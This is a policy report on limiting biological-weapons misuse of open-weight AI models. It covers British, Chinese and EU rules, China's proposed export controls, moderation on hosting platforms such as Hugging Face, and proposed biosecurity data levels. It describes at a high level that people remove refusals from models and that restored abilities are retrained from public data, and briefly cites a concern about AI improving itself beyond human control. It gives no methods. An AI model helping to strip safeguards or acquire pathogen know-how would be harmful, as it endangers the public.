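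Some open-weight developers are within reach of British law. Google DeepMind, which makes the open-weight Gemma models, has its headquarters in London, and many foreign developers have British offices or customers. The EU already applies its rules to foreign companies that supply its market. A British law could similarly require these companies to notify a regulator and allow independent tests before they publish weights, without setting a fixed pass mark. It would not cover developers with no British business, but it would give officials information that they can now only request.

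The voluntary system is weakest when a company and the government disagree. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law notes that developers use different thresholds and judge their own systems against them. Özcan and colleagues argue that self-assessment is not enough without outside oversight. If the Institute concluded that a new open model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, ministers could warn the public and press the company to wait, but could not stop the release.

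Ministers are also seeking an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Burnham wants to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Downing Street's four aims for it include independent checks on developers and keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The Commons committee wants the G20 talks to cover high-risk releases and model access, but says they must not delay safeguards at home. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the developers that a British statute would not.

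## How does China promote open models and guard against weapons misuse?

China's government encourages companies to publish model weights, and no Chinese rule appears to require a biological test first. Official experts have warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, but only in voluntary guidance. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on the weights of the largest and highest-ranked Chinese models. The proposal would give officials advance notice of many important open releases, but its AI entries concern hacking, sensitive data and valuable technology, and do not mention biology.

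### Why the government and companies favour open weights

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy and public services. The guidelines support open-source communities that share models, tools and datasets, and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source work. A month earlier, the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan presents open source as a way to make AI cheaper for other countries to adopt. It also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits free exchange to non-sensitive technical resources.

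The government repeated the offer at the 2026 conference. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning body) and other departments released a plan for international cooperation on AI. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry digest, lists sharing the open-source ecosystem and cooperating on safety among the plan's eight actions.

Companies have their own reasons for publishing weights. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), Chinese developers that were catching up with American laboratories gave up some revenue for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A foreign company reluctant to send its data to a server in China can run a downloaded model on its own machines. This also helps developers that are short of advanced chips, because users supply the computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that publishing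 its work earned the company respect and made it more attractive to talented people.

These incentives could weaken as companies catch up with their rivals. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the full version's weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

### Weapons misuse in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks

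The main official guidance on AI risk comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. In Version 1.0, TC260 asked developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training.

Version 2.0 kept that request and explained the danger in more detail. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models are trained on knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 warned that extremists might acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model the relevant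 ones along with the user's question. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in their filtered models, so data exclusion alone can't prevent the misuse that TC260 describes.

Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that a defect in a published model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" if they start from a capable one. It gives open-source developers little advice beyond calling for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment would help companies that build on a faulty model, but would do little to stop someone from deliberately removing a sound model's safeguards.

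Other parts of version 2.0 suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. TC260 proposed "one-click control" to stop an AI system in an extreme situation, but a developer cannot stop copies of a model that others have downloaded. TC260 also suggested grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Before an open release, a developer can estimate only the first of these.

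The framework is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the American AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, have already taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that contributed to version 2.0, so large developers probably know what may become compulsory. Neither the labelling rules nor the grading standard would require developers to test a model's biological abilities before publishing it.

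Attention has since moved to other dangers. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) emphasises automated cyberattacks, online risks that spill over into the physical world, and AI that improves itself beyond human control, but does not mention biological weapons. A new appendix covers AI agents, and the opening principles make promoting innovation the first priority.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

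The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It treats biological misuse as a risk that developers should measure, and it links the results to deployment decisions.

A red line marks a risk that the developer should not tolerate, and a yellow line serves as an early warning. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can deploy it normally and keep monitoring it. If it is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

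The laboratory tested leading models against these lines in a companion report and found that none crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of them were already between the two lines for biological and chemical risks, and said that firmer conclusions would require more detailed study of the threats. This is weak evidence of how dangerous the models of mid-2025 were, because the laboratory did not show that they had reached that range.

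It matters more for open release, because a developer can't control who uses a public download. Read strictly, the framework would therefore keep a model's weights private once the model crossed the yellow line for biology, unless the developer could show that safeguards in the weights would last. This makes the framework stricter than anything the Chinese government has published, though it is voluntary and developers would apply it themselves.

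### Binding rules for public services

China does have compulsory rules for generative AI. The Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023 apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. In *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a provider must normally file its service with the CAC, though an app that uses a model already on file can go through a simpler registration. The provider is also legally responsible for the content its service produces.

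The rules do not cover companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company that uses DeepSeek's weights to run a public chatbot has to comply, but using the same weights for internal work or running the model at home generally does not create a public service. Publishing weights also seems different from providing a service that generates text, so the duties probably don't apply to the upload. Most large Chinese developers also run public chatbots, which do go through filing.

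Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the core aim of China's binding AI rules so far. Privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have played a smaller part. The filing system seems to have done little to make models refuse dangerous biological questions. In SecureBio's test, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused very few risky questions and GLM-5.2 only about a third. Even a stricter filing test would apply mainly to services inside China, not to weights downloaded elsewhere.

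### The export proposal of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest medicine and solar power. According to a second article by Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the ministries would ban six of the AI technologies from export and require a licence for the other 17.

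The most important entry for open models covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, the source code, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the methods for training and running the model efficiently. A company would need a licence to export any of these if its model met at least one of three tests:

- training used at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
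- the model ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is almost the same as the one in the American state laws. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October, a fifth of the threshold. By those estimates, no released Chinese model had yet reached it.

The size test fits Chinese models better than the compute test, because many of them, like DeepSeek V3, use only a small share of their weights for each word fragment. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. At six operations per active weight for each fragment, it would have to train on about 175 trillion fragments to reach 10^26 operations, or 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But it exceeds the size threshold regardless of how much text it trains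 on. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and expects other developers to pass that size soon. A developer could still avoid the size test by keeping its model just below the threshold.

The ranking test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. The ministries list overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety and training efficiency as possible measures, but do not say whose rankings count. A popular but fairly weak model might qualify through its usage, and an unusually safe one through its safety score. A developer that publishes weights on the first day may not know whether its model is in the top ten, because outsiders usually test models after release.

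### Selling weights and giving them away

If a model meets one of these tests, its treatment would depend on how its developer offers it abroad. The table draws on the ministry's explanation and Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app or website | No export licence |
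| Puts a "lightweight" version on users' devices | No export licence, but the ministries have not defined "lightweight" |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence, with details still to come |
| Shares weights that are already public | No export licence |

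In its published answers to questions, the Ministry of Commerce says automatic licensing would support an open-source ecosystem by letting open-source exports go ahead more or less as soon as the developer reports them. But Greenberg Traurig points out that a new model is not already public, so the developer would still have to go through licensing before the first upload. After that, the exclusion for public technology applies and the weights can circulate freely.

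This arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to prevent misuse, since an open release brings users and influence while a private sale can give a competitor an advantage. A company that delivers weights to one named customer, whom officials could investigate, would have to go through an ordinary licence application. It would get automatic approval if it gave the same weights to everyone, including people it would refuse as customers.

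The automatic licences apply only to restricted technology. The ministries would ban the export of models that developers train on China's "core data", the most sensitive official category, and offer as a service. Publishing the weights of such a model would make them available abroad, so the developer would have to keep them private. This is the closest the proposal comes to a rule against open release, and it concerns the secrecy of the data.

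### Whether any entry concerns biological misuse

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposed entries, shows that they address hacking more directly than any other AI misuse. The ministries would ban the export of AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. They would require a licence for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Other entries cover agents, chips, computing clusters, the detection of fake media, and translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages. None of the AI entries in the summary mentions biology.

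One of the five biomedical entries would ban the export of certain techniques for giving pathogens new abilities, with none of the exceptions that apply to medical technology. The Ministry of Commerce says the ban is needed to protect human health and national biosecurity. Zhu Haidan, an analyst at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that this entry is mainly about preventing the spread of high-risk technology, while the entries on gene therapies are more about protecting Chinese industry.

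The pathogen entry applies to laboratory technology. A general-purpose model that can discuss such techniques would probably not count as that technology, because the ban would otherwise cover almost any model with a good knowledge of biology. The answer is less clear for a model built specifically to carry out this work, and the ministries do not appear to have addressed that case.

Models of DNA and proteins are also unlikely to meet the compute or size tests. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has a twentieth of the required weights and used less than a hundredth of the required compute. It could qualify only through the ranking test, if officials treat it as a large model and accept protein design as a specialised ability.

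Another entry, which requires a licence to export models trained on "important data" and offered as a service, could cover models trained on biological data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the CAC defines such data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, economic operation, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Unpublished data on dangerous pathogens might well meet that definition. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for data that is lawfully available to the public. This would cover the viral sequences in open databases, such as those that Wei and colleagues used to retrain Evo 2.

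The emphasis on hacking reflects recent experience. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. No comparable record exists for biology, but Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would "soon" have enough biological ability to do harm. The ministries could respond by adding an AI entry for biological weapons, modelled on the one for malicious code. That entry would prohibit export, so an open release could not receive automatic licensing.

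### Registration since 16 October

The proposal's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the ministries adopt the revised list, exporters must register any of the 40 technologies before sending them abroad. This also covers exports that had already begun. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership to a foreign party, authorises someone abroad to use technology from China, or passes into foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. An open licence also authorises people abroad to use the weights, so a developer has good reason to register before publishing.

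The registration form asks for the recipient, the user, the end use and the level of secrecy. A developer can't usefully answer the first three for a public download. The form also asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. None of the items ChinaTalk lists concerns safety tests. Companies have to decide for themselves whether they need to register.

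DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said on 22 October, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This was six days after the rule took effect, so registration had not delayed them much. Neither company appears on ChinaTalk's list of those with models above 2 trillion weights. They may have registered because of their models' rankings or another entry, or as a precaution. The claim comes from state media, which had an interest in showing that the new rule would not obstruct open source.

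Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals. Registration therefore remains compulsory, but the licence requirements, bans and promised exceptions are not yet in force.

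### A lever over open release, or protection for technology

Supporters of the safety interpretation can cite the ministry's explanation. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying the technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired it. That argument applies to biological weapons as much as to cyberattacks. The rule would also apply before a model is uploaded, when officials can still stop its release. Once a licensing process exists, officials could use it to withhold automatic approval from a dangerous model or ask for test results.

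Most of the details fit the protection of technology better. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies in which China's strength gives it leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. The government added algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The rule on foreign control would also cover deals like the one Chinese authorities reversed, Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins. The tests for large models measure size and success, so a small model that was exceptionally good at virology could leave the country without a licence if it stayed out of the top ten.

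The two aims partly overlap in Chinese policy. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets, which gives officials a reason to control them, whether to prevent misuse or to keep an advantage. Beijing could come to view models' biological abilities the same way.

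For now, the text is better explained by technology protection than by preventing misuse, though the registration system could later serve either purpose. That will depend mostly on the conditions for an automatic licence. If the ministries ask only who owns the model and where it is going, they will record open releases without judging their safety. If they also ask what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, China would have a check on biological capability before publication that neither the US federal government nor the UK can currently impose.

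## Can model-hosting platforms keep dangerous models from spreading?

Hosting platforms can make a dangerous model harder to find and run, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, the largest platform, has rules on sexual images, malware and private data, but it does not appear to have one on biological weapons. No platform is publicly known to have removed or restricted a model on biological grounds, and neither EU nor US law clearly requires platforms to do so. A ban enforced through platforms would mostly deter casual users, who are the least able to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

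### What platforms do and what they control

Developers usually publish weights by uploading them to a platform, where others can search for models, read a description called a model card, and download the files. *The ATOM Report* (2026) calls Hugging Face the primary destination for open models. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and has 18 million developer users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). China bans the site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, and Alibaba's ModelScope plays a similar role there. GitHub mainly stores code, including programs that load models from elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud catalogues that let customers use published models on rented servers without downloading them.

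A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can filter requests and close accounts, much like the provider of a hosted model. A platform that only offers model files for download has fewer options, and most of them work poorly for biology.

| Control | What the platform can do | Weakness for biologically capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Prohibit certain kinds of model | Someone has to find out what the model can do |
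| Gated downloads | Make users log in, share contact details and accept terms | On Hugging Face the uploader decides whether to gate, and approved users can pass the files on |
| Identity checks | Confirm who a user is | A name and an email address prove little |
| Scanning | Check uploaded files for malware | The scan does not measure what a model knows |
| Search ranking | Leave a model out of search results | Direct links still work |
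| Takedown | Delete the files or close the account | Earlier downloads remain |

Limiting access to approved users has failed before. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had shared them on a peer-to-peer network, where users copy files directly from one another. Biosecurity researchers have since proposed stricter forms of managed access.

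### What the rules cover

In *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the policy as it stood in August 2026. None of the quoted clauses mentions biological weapons or biological models. The closest one requires uploaders to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". The second category might include instructions for a biological attack, but ConductAtlas' label for the clause suggests that it applies only to users in Australia.

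Hugging Face's policy bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy does not seem to contain a similar ban on content that helps design a pathogen.

Hugging Face could still remove a hazardous biological model, because its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to delete anything at its sole discretion if it has a concern. The company also reserves the right to moderate new kinds of content as AI develops, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. But it has not published a method for judging biological models, and developers cannot tell in advance which ones it would refuse.

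The moderation system is also better suited to other harms. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent its core value and said it would help users and uploaders settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". This can work when a person objects to a model of their own face, but a dangerous biological model may have no identifiable victim to complain. According to the company's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. This could backfire for a biological hazard, because anyone reading the report would learn which model to download.

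GitHub's rules for AI tools prohibit some uses, such as producing terrorist content or intimate images without consent, but none of the prohibited uses involves biology. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, staff look at how a project is configured, marketed and documented. This review helps against a tool advertised for abuse, but much less against a capable virology model with a neutral scientific description. It is unclear whether ModelScope has any rule on hazardous biology.

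A platform for biologists can set more explicit rules. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using its services for research related to biological weapons or for reconstructing restricted agents. Biohub can enforce this policy on its own servers, but it has no practical way to monitor a model that someone runs on their own hardware.

Developers on Hugging Face can also set conditions on the use of their models, but most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 256 cards contained words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, though this doesn't show that the developers tested for those risks. Only 106 of the models had an acceptable use policy. About 61% used permissive licences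 such as Apache 2.0, which leave little legal room for restrictions on use.

### Known removals

The models Hugging Face has reportedly removed involved hacking, impersonation and sexual images. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, and many remained.

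Hugging Face has been inconsistent about which models it removes. A co-founder took down a model that generated songs imitating Xi Jinping, citing impersonation and the licence of the underlying software, but 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed only some of the models that journalists had sent it.

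In the best-documented test of a takedown, payment companies pressed Civitai, an image-model platform, into banning models of real people in May 2025. Users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that concealed their purpose, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some remained available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, found that one archive of such models relied mainly on a small number of Hugging Face repositories, most without meaningful descriptions. Since Hugging Face depends heavily on user reports, its moderators could easily miss a biological model uploaded under a misleading name or without a meaningful description.

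Platforms can block harmful models more effectively when they know what to look for. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Moderators can often recognise such models from their labels and sample images. Recognising a dangerous biological model would take specialist testing, and Hugging Face would have to do it for a very large number of uploads.

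Hugging Face also moderates little on its own servers. Its Spaces feature runs users' AI applications, so the company could filter what they produce. A 2026 audit of Spaces by the non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% had any output moderation, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The audit concerned sexual images, but it suggests that the company does not fully use the controls it has.

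There appears to be no public report of Hugging Face, ModelScope or GitHub removing or gating a model on biological grounds. A platform could have done so quietly, and outside researchers have paid far more attention to sexual images and hacking.

### Models advertised as having no refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the largest count of altered models. The company identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other users had converted these into 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each altered model. Excluding compressed versions, the number of altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a tool automated much of the work in late 2025.

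These figures are approximate, since a language model classified the entries without human checks and 10a Labs did not cover ModelScope or private sharing. Altered models still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites an earlier study that found they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

More than 1,000 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, and three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions. Hugging Face could therefore reduce the supply faster by acting against a few large copiers than by pursuing every producer. After 10a Labs collected its data, Hugging Face removed one of the three accounts, which had published 936 compressed versions. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models persist elsewhere.

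The biological danger is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. About 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop and far smaller than the strongest open models. Removing a small model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used altered models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The main categories it describes are chatbots, security tools, document processing and sexual content, none of which is biological. But the same accounts could copy a much more capable model just as quickly, though fewer people could run it.

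### What the law requires of a host

*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* confirms that uploading a model to a platform does not make the platform its provider under the EU AI Act, so Hugging Face is a provider only for models that it develops and publishes itself. The Act's distributor category applies to AI systems rather than models. The Commission's power to ask for a model's restriction or recall is directed at providers, so it could ask a developer to delete a model but could not use that power to order Hugging Face to delete a copy uploaded by a third party.

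The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, applies directly to hosts. A host must give people an easy way to report content they believe is illegal, decide on each report carefully and without undue delay, and explain its decisions. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what users upload. But if a report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis and the host does not act promptly, the host can become liable for the content.

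This procedure covers illegal content, and no EU law makes a model illegal just for being good at virology. A report that a model could help make a weapon would therefore probably not oblige Hugging Face to remove it. The case for removal would be stronger if the Commission had already restricted the model under the AI Act, but it is uncertain whether a restriction would make other people's copies illegal.

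The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess wider risks, including risks to public health and security. Hugging Face has 18 million developers worldwide, so it is probably below this threshold, though the law also counts visitors without accounts. The company hopes to reach 100 million developers, so the duty could apply to it later.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It probably covers uploaded weights, though courts have had little opportunity to decide. The protection does not extend to federal crimes, such as knowingly helping an organisation acquire a biological weapon, but a general host would rarely know it was doing so. Copyright is another exception, and a company that claims a model infringes its copyright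 can send Hugging Face a formal takedown notice. A biosecurity official with evidence that a model is dangerous can only ask the platform to remove it.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate developers who train very large models. A platform that only hosts other people's files is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under the main provisions.

Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain why models are hard to fit into laws like these. A model can contain content, as a book does, but it is also a tool with many uses. A host can judge whether a photograph is illegal by looking at it, but whether a model's use is legal depends mostly on what someone does after downloading it.

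### Would a ban work through platforms and clouds?

MacCarthy's proposed ban depends on US law reaching platforms like Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

How quickly a model spreads depends on its size. If a developer stores each weight in half a byte, a common form of compression, a model with 120 billion weights is a 60-gigabyte file that takes about 8 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would be about 1,400 gigabytes and take just over three hours. A biological model with a billion weights would take about four seconds.

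Peng is therefore right that removing a model after publication cannot stop every copy. Even if American officials acted the same day, ModelScope and users of peer-to-peer networks could continue to host the files. Mistral released its first model through such a network in 2023, so a developer does not need a platform's permission to publish.

MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the largest models, because few people own servers that can run them and most would have to rent. A cloud company can easily remove a model from its catalogue, but finding customers who load their own copy onto rented chips would require inspecting their private work. Khawam also argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints, the places that most users have to pass through.

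A ban could still reduce use even if it did not stop every copy. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on altered models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the surge in new models. The rise coincided with the growth of a service that made such models easy to install. Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available, although this is only a correlation. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users that closed in 2025 after a critical service provider withdrew. A hosting platform cannot shut down a model in the same way, because downloaded copies work without the platform.

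These examples involve harms that casual users can cause with a few clicks. Most casual users couldn't make a biological weapon even with a model's help, and the small, partly trained groups that might gain most from such a model would probably make the effort to find another copy. Taking down a biologically capable model would therefore prevent less harm than taking down a deepfake model. It would still be worth doing if it took few resources, especially as AI agents reduce the skill needed to operate biological models.

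Governments have even less influence over biological models through cloud providers, because many of these models run on a single graphics processor. A ban on such a model would depend almost entirely on preventing its first upload. A platform could keep a new model private while specialists tested it, but this would delay only developers who agreed to wait.

### Private gatekeepers and the Nvidia deal

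Removing models more readily would also affect legitimate researchers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack on its servers after closed models refused to help. GLM-5.2 also refuses relatively few dangerous biology questions. If Hugging Face had removed permissive models for biosecurity reasons, it might have deleted the one its own security team needed.

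Biologists would have similar problems because many of their models build on someone else's published weights. Hugging Face's terms give it wide discretion, so a laboratory might lose access to a model without knowing which rule it had broken. Users can complain to the company or, in the EU, take a dispute to a certified outside body. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, considers how mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments, might contribute to an attack. Hugging Face has to balance these risks without a government standard.

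On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these decisions, for about $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would continue to support models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Those promises address worries about competition, and The Indian Express reports no promises about dangerous models.

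US antitrust officials want to know whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over one of the main routes by which people get AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Their inquiry concerns competition, but the same concentration would make safety rules easier to enforce, because Nvidia could remove a model from the place where most people look for it.

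Nvidia's incentives are mixed. It gains when more people download open models, because it sells the chips that run them and publishes models of its own. It also signed the White House Accord, which commits it to biosecurity controls, though it is unclear whether these would cover other companies' models on Hugging Face. The federal government could probably put more pressure on Nvidia than on a smaller independent company, because Nvidia needs export licences to sell its advanced chips in some countries.

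Developers who distrust Nvidia could move to other platforms, and rival chipmakers already have reason to move. If many moved to hosts outside the United States, an American ban would affect fewer of the people who download models.

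## What limits on open release do biosecurity researchers propose?

Most biosecurity researchers who propose limits on open release want narrow ones that would leave the great majority of models and data public. Some would restrict sensitive training data, while others would restrict the riskiest biological tools or any model that fails a safety standard. RAND's strategy adds checks on DNA orders, detection of misuse and rapid response to outbreaks. No government appears to have adopted the proposed limits on data or models. Critics argue that today's models add too little risk to justify the limits.

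### Biosecurity Data Levels

Evo 2's developers left sensitive viruses out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability using public sequences. One response is to control who can get the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type might help a model learn dangerous skills. Each level adds to the controls of the one below. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

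| Level | Data, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses behave, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses behave, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
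| BDL-4 | Altered viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at BDL-0. Scientists using data at the top two levels would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. Approved users run their code there, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records this way. A team could train a model inside such a system, but if it used highly hazardous data, it could not take the weights out, so it could not release them openly.

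An independent Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress, would write the rules. For example, the lead scientist of a university study on how easily a human virus spreads would classify the planned data before collecting any, probably at BDL-3. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. The Board itself would review the most worrying experiments. The rules would also cover companies, whereas many earlier American rules on risky research applied only to institutions that took federal money. If Congress moved slowly, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biology research, could issue a first version.

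Researchers who favor controlling data argue that computing power and coding skills are now widely available, while good pathogen data still takes money and expertise to produce. If a developer trains a model without hazardous data, these controls could also make it safer to publish the weights by keeping attackers from getting the data they would need to restore the missing ability.

### Objections to controlling data

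The proposed rules would apply only to new data, so sequences already in public databases would stay there. BDLs would not have stopped Wei and colleagues from retraining Evo 2. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an introduction to an interview with proposal co-author Jassi Pannu, acknowledges that some very sensitive information is already online but predicts that the amount of biological data will grow enormously.

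The proposal therefore depends on future data being much more useful to an attacker than what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be, because measurements of how a virus behaves should teach a model more than sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already make predictions about viruses from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the framework if models could learn enough that way. They describe the tiers as hypotheses to test.

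The rules would also burden research on pathogens, most seriously during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, suggests that much early research on the virus might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic that March.

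Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during an outbreak. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide this before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. The post calls for a quick exception that doesn't require a committee to deliberate. A rule could lift restrictions automatically when a health agency reported a new human virus, but this would also release the data when it might be most useful for misuse.

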